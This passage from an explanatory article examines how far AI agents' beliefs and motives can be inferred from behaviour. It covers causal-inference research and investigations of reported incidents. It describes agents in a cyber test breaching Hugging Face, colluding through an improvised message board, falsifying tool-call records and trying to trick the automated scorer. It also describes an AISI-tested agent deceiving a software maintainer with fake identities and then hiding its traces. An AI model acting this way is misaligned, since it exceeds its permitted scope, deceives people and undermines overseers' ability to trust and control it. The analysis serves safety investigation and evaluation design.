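This confidence depends heavily on the assumption. If there were a third type of agent, equally likely beforehand, that picked a colour at random, the probability that this agent was of that type would be one third after one red pill. The 0.992 would then fall to about 0.83. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that without a suitable reference class, meaning a population of similar agents, nobody can make a meaningful claim about what this agent would have done. An analyst with access to the agent and the room doesn't need the assumption, because they can open the other gate and swap the pills.

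Interventions can also show which of two agents is leading. In a third experiment, a red and a blue agent stepped left or right at the same moment. One chose its direction at random and the other copied it, apart from occasional random steps. Watching alone, for however long, leaves each agent equally likely to be the leader. The researchers calculated how the probability that the blue agent leads would change if the red agent were forced left. It rises from 0.5 to 0.82 if the blue agent goes right, and falls to 0.36 if the blue agent goes left. The fall is smaller because a leader would also go left half the time.

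### What behaviour alone leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer could learn with unlimited data but no new interventions, under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chooses whatever that model predicts will give the best result on average. The observer can see the quantity the agent is trying to maximise and knows what follows each available action. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

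Even then, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how often each works. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that the AI might have learned. Both fit everything the observer has seen, but their equations give these success rates:

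| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| As observed, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The AI will choose treatment 1 for the new patients if it has learned the first model and treatment 0 if it has learned the second. More observations of the old patients can't show which model it has learned. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows only that conditions have changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

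Even in the familiar environment, an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal some of its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues say that an agent regards a decision as fair to someone if it believes the expected result would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. If the average result is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference the agent believes group membership would make can be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so behaviour can't establish whether an agent believes its decision is unfair or close to fair.

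Beliefs about harm are more constrained. A decision harms someone, in this sense, if they would have done better under the alternative. Support agent A's results in the first section are consistent with 0 to 20 spoiled tickets in every 100, so if A is grounded, it may believe any number in that range. These limits follow from Bellot and colleagues' definition. The formula printed in their theorem gives a range of 58 to 78, which is impossible when only 20 tickets in 100 fail.

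Weaker assumptions widen the ranges. If the agent pursues something other than what the observer measures, and nobody knows how the two are related, the observations place no limits on how it might behave in a new environment. Watching the agent in several environments where an experimenter has set the relevant variables, as in the maze tests, narrows the ranges. The result covers only what people can infer from behaviour. It does not rule out learning more from other evidence, such as the agent's internal workings or the reasoning it writes down.

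### The breach of Hugging Face

Investigators faced these questions outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the METR investigation.

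OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they shared a service for installing software. They could leave messages for each other there and exploit previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. OpenAI also switched off the filters it uses in public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Many tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw.

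The instructions did not call for anything like the breach. They told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another route. Agents that found the message board received requests from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, but through an official tool.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. The intrusion was therefore deliberate, but what the agents hoped to gain from it is still unexplained.

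About 95% of the agents involved were running an internal research model, and the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages also depend on how many agents OpenAI launched with each model, so they don't show that the research model was more inclined to attack. Comparing the models would require knowing what share of each model's agents joined when given the same tasks and budgets.

### Evidence about the motive

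In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI similarly reported that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded instead that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

The order of events supports METR. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret code as proof of success. Within hours of setting up the message board, and more than two days before the attack, agents had worked out how to produce these codes without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. Many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to search for a legitimate solution.

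The agents effectively had the answers already and kept going, as one would expect if they wanted something else. But this was not a planned experiment, and the agents' aims were mixed. The first request for Hugging Face credentials came from an agent that wanted to see a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. The dataset could help with either aim. One of the main coordinators also hoped to find a way to replace the target programs with easier ones.

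An experiment could test METR's conclusion directly by giving some agents a full description of the scorer, including its check on how they obtained the code, but no solutions. These agents should mostly stop attacking Hugging Face if their main aim is to understand the scorer, but continue if they are looking for solutions. Other agents could get solutions to the tasks that have one, but no information about the scorer.

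METR couldn't run such an experiment because it had no access to the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and ended its own researchers' access too. METR's conclusion therefore rests on records of a single episode.

The agents were also mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on the check that worried them, so they could have passed by submitting the codes. To explain their choices, an investigator has to know what the agents believed as well as what was true. Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour alone may reveal little about what an agent believes.

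### How far to trust written reasoning

METR's evidence about beliefs came mostly from the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model writes for itself before acting. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of this reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but they showed no interest in changing their recorded reasoning. One apparently assumed that nobody would log its thoughts. These observations make it less likely that the agents wrote their reasoning to mislead a reader.

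The records have weaknesses. Around 7% of the transcripts contain tool calls that agents falsified, although METR found only small and obvious tests of this technique. METR also had too much text to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR's staff checked what they could by hand but say they can't rule out deliberately misleading analysis.

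Even an accurate transcript is only an observation, so it doesn't establish that an agent's stated reason caused its choice. An agent that writes "I need to understand the scorer" might have made the same choice without that thought, for example because the other agents were already attacking. The investigator can treat the stated reason as a hypothesis about what the choice depends on, then change that factor and see whether the choice changes. Here, the hypothesis fits facts that don't depend on the agents' explanations, such as the date when they obtained the codes, which makes METR's conclusion more credible than the transcripts alone would.

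### How OpenAI divided the causes

OpenAI attributes the breach to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. As evidence about the tasks, it reports that the 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

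Agents didn't choose their tasks, so differences between the agents are unlikely to explain this difference. But impossibility itself may not have caused it. Agents probably also worked longer on unsolved tasks, which gave them more time to find the board, and OpenAI reports that participation rose with the amount of reasoning. An experimenter could separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of working longer by giving agents the same budget on possible and impossible tasks.

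The evidence about messages is harder to interpret. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The others may have been following their peers or responding to the new opportunity. As with the red and blue agents, watching them act together can't show which. An experimenter could give some agents the discovery without the other messages and see how many attacked.

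In a later experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym, comparing the simple instructions it uses for research with the software and instructions it uses in its products. In preliminary results, switching to the product set-up could cut the rate by more than 99%. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the set-up, but OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so it's unclear which mattered. ExploitGym's own instructions had already forbidden other routes, so a prohibition alone is evidently not enough to prevent these attacks.

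The breach also had causes in training. OpenAI found that it had rewarded some agents for getting around restrictions. One of them had to recreate a program without seeing it, but copied the original and received the reward. During one of the research model's training runs, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent. The reward probably strengthened this behaviour, but a model might also probe more as it becomes more capable. Comparing it with a model trained without those rewards would help show how much the rewards contributed. METR's investigation did not cover training, but The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work.

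People at OpenAI also made decisions that affected the outcome. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI made several fixes and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, the day before agents began the new message board. If OpenAI had kept the tests off, those agents would not have attacked Hugging Face, so the restart is a but-for cause of the breach. The choices of the agents that first broke in are also but-for causes if no other agents would have broken in instead.

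Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says some of them could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". Warnings do look clearer to people who know what followed, but hindsight accounts for only part of the criticism, because the responders in June already knew about the message board and its link to the test.

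### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI had an interest in blaming the breach on an unusual test rather than on its models' general tendencies, because customers would then have less to fear from its products. Its claim that the circumstances were rare is hard to reconcile with its own report, which describes agents using improvised message boards in May and taking over internal software in June. The fall to one hundredth also helps its case, and outsiders would need to repeat the experiment to confirm it. OpenAI's admission that training had rewarded similar behaviour is more credible because it counts against the company.

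METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR reports that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also asked METR to add the question of whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour, the question most likely to shift responsibility from the model to the test. METR answered that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This may still be right, and OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks support it.

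METR says it considered how its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions. It disagrees with OpenAI about the motive, which suggests that it reached its conclusion on that point independently.

### The 122 runs in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave seven models the same cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs, using two versions of a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took actions on the real internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Its figures imply this division between the models:

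| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI deliberately allowed internet access and had switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the agents didn't have to break out of anything. They were told to solve the challenge, and nobody told them to deceive anyone. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had not explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing on the internet.

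In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to behave that way.

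The agent's response to a setback is evidence that it deceived people to get approval, not by accident. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The original approach no longer led to approval, so the agent looked for others that might. This resembles the second row of the table about backups, although here events caused the change, not an experimenter.

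AISI doesn't know whether the agent understood that the maintainer was a real person. An agent that thought he was simulated might have done the same. Researchers could test whether this belief matters by simulating everyone the agents can contact, then credibly telling some agents that these people are real and others that they are simulated. If the deception stopped only among agents told that the people were real, the agents would have been willing to deceive a simulated person but not a real one.

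AISI also found that it had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. But in other runs the agent acted the same way even though it had everything it needed. The fault was therefore not necessary for the behaviour, though it may have made the behaviour more common. To measure the fault's effect, one would compare the share of runs with unsanctioned actions with and without the fault, separately for each model.

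The rate was 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But they weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. Mythos 5 could be more inclined to act this way, or the difference could come from one unusual run that influenced several others.

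AISI was investigating its own test, so its interests differ from OpenAI's. Any responsibility assigned to the model reduces the share that falls on AISI's choices. AISI still reports its misconfigured instructions and inadequate monitoring, and says it intends to have METR review the incident.

### When the test itself is misconfigured

Anthropic also disclosed breaches in July. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Meta likewise cited a misconfigured test in its August statement.

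A misconfiguration can explain how an agent was able to reach a real organisation, but not whether the agent chose to exceed its task. If the test presented the organisation as the assigned target, the agent chose to attack its target, and the target was real by accident. If the agent could see that the organisation was outside the test and attacked it anyway, it chose to exceed its task. Correcting the configuration would prevent both kinds of breach in that test, so we can't tell which kind they were from the fact that they stopped.

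An experimenter could tell a choice from an accident in a closed simulation by varying how clearly the target is out of bounds. In one version, the instructions would name it as the target. In the other, they would name a different target, and the original would carry signs that it belonged to an uninvolved company. A model that attacks the original target only in the first version is following its assignment, even if a mistake in the assignment leads it to a real company. If the model attacks it in both versions, correcting the test would not be enough to fix the problem.

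A closed simulation also lets an evaluator compare two models under the same conditions without putting a real organisation at risk. Suppose the first model carries out an attack outside its task in 30% of runs and the second does so in 6%. The difference of 24 percentage points is the ΔP of using the first model instead of the second.

These percentages count completed attacks, so they combine a model's inclination to attack with its ability to succeed. If both models tried in 30% of runs but the second usually failed, they could produce these same percentages. Counting attempts too would separate inclination from ability. An operator needs the combined figure to decide how much access to give each model, but a developer trying to change a model's choices needs to know how often it tries.
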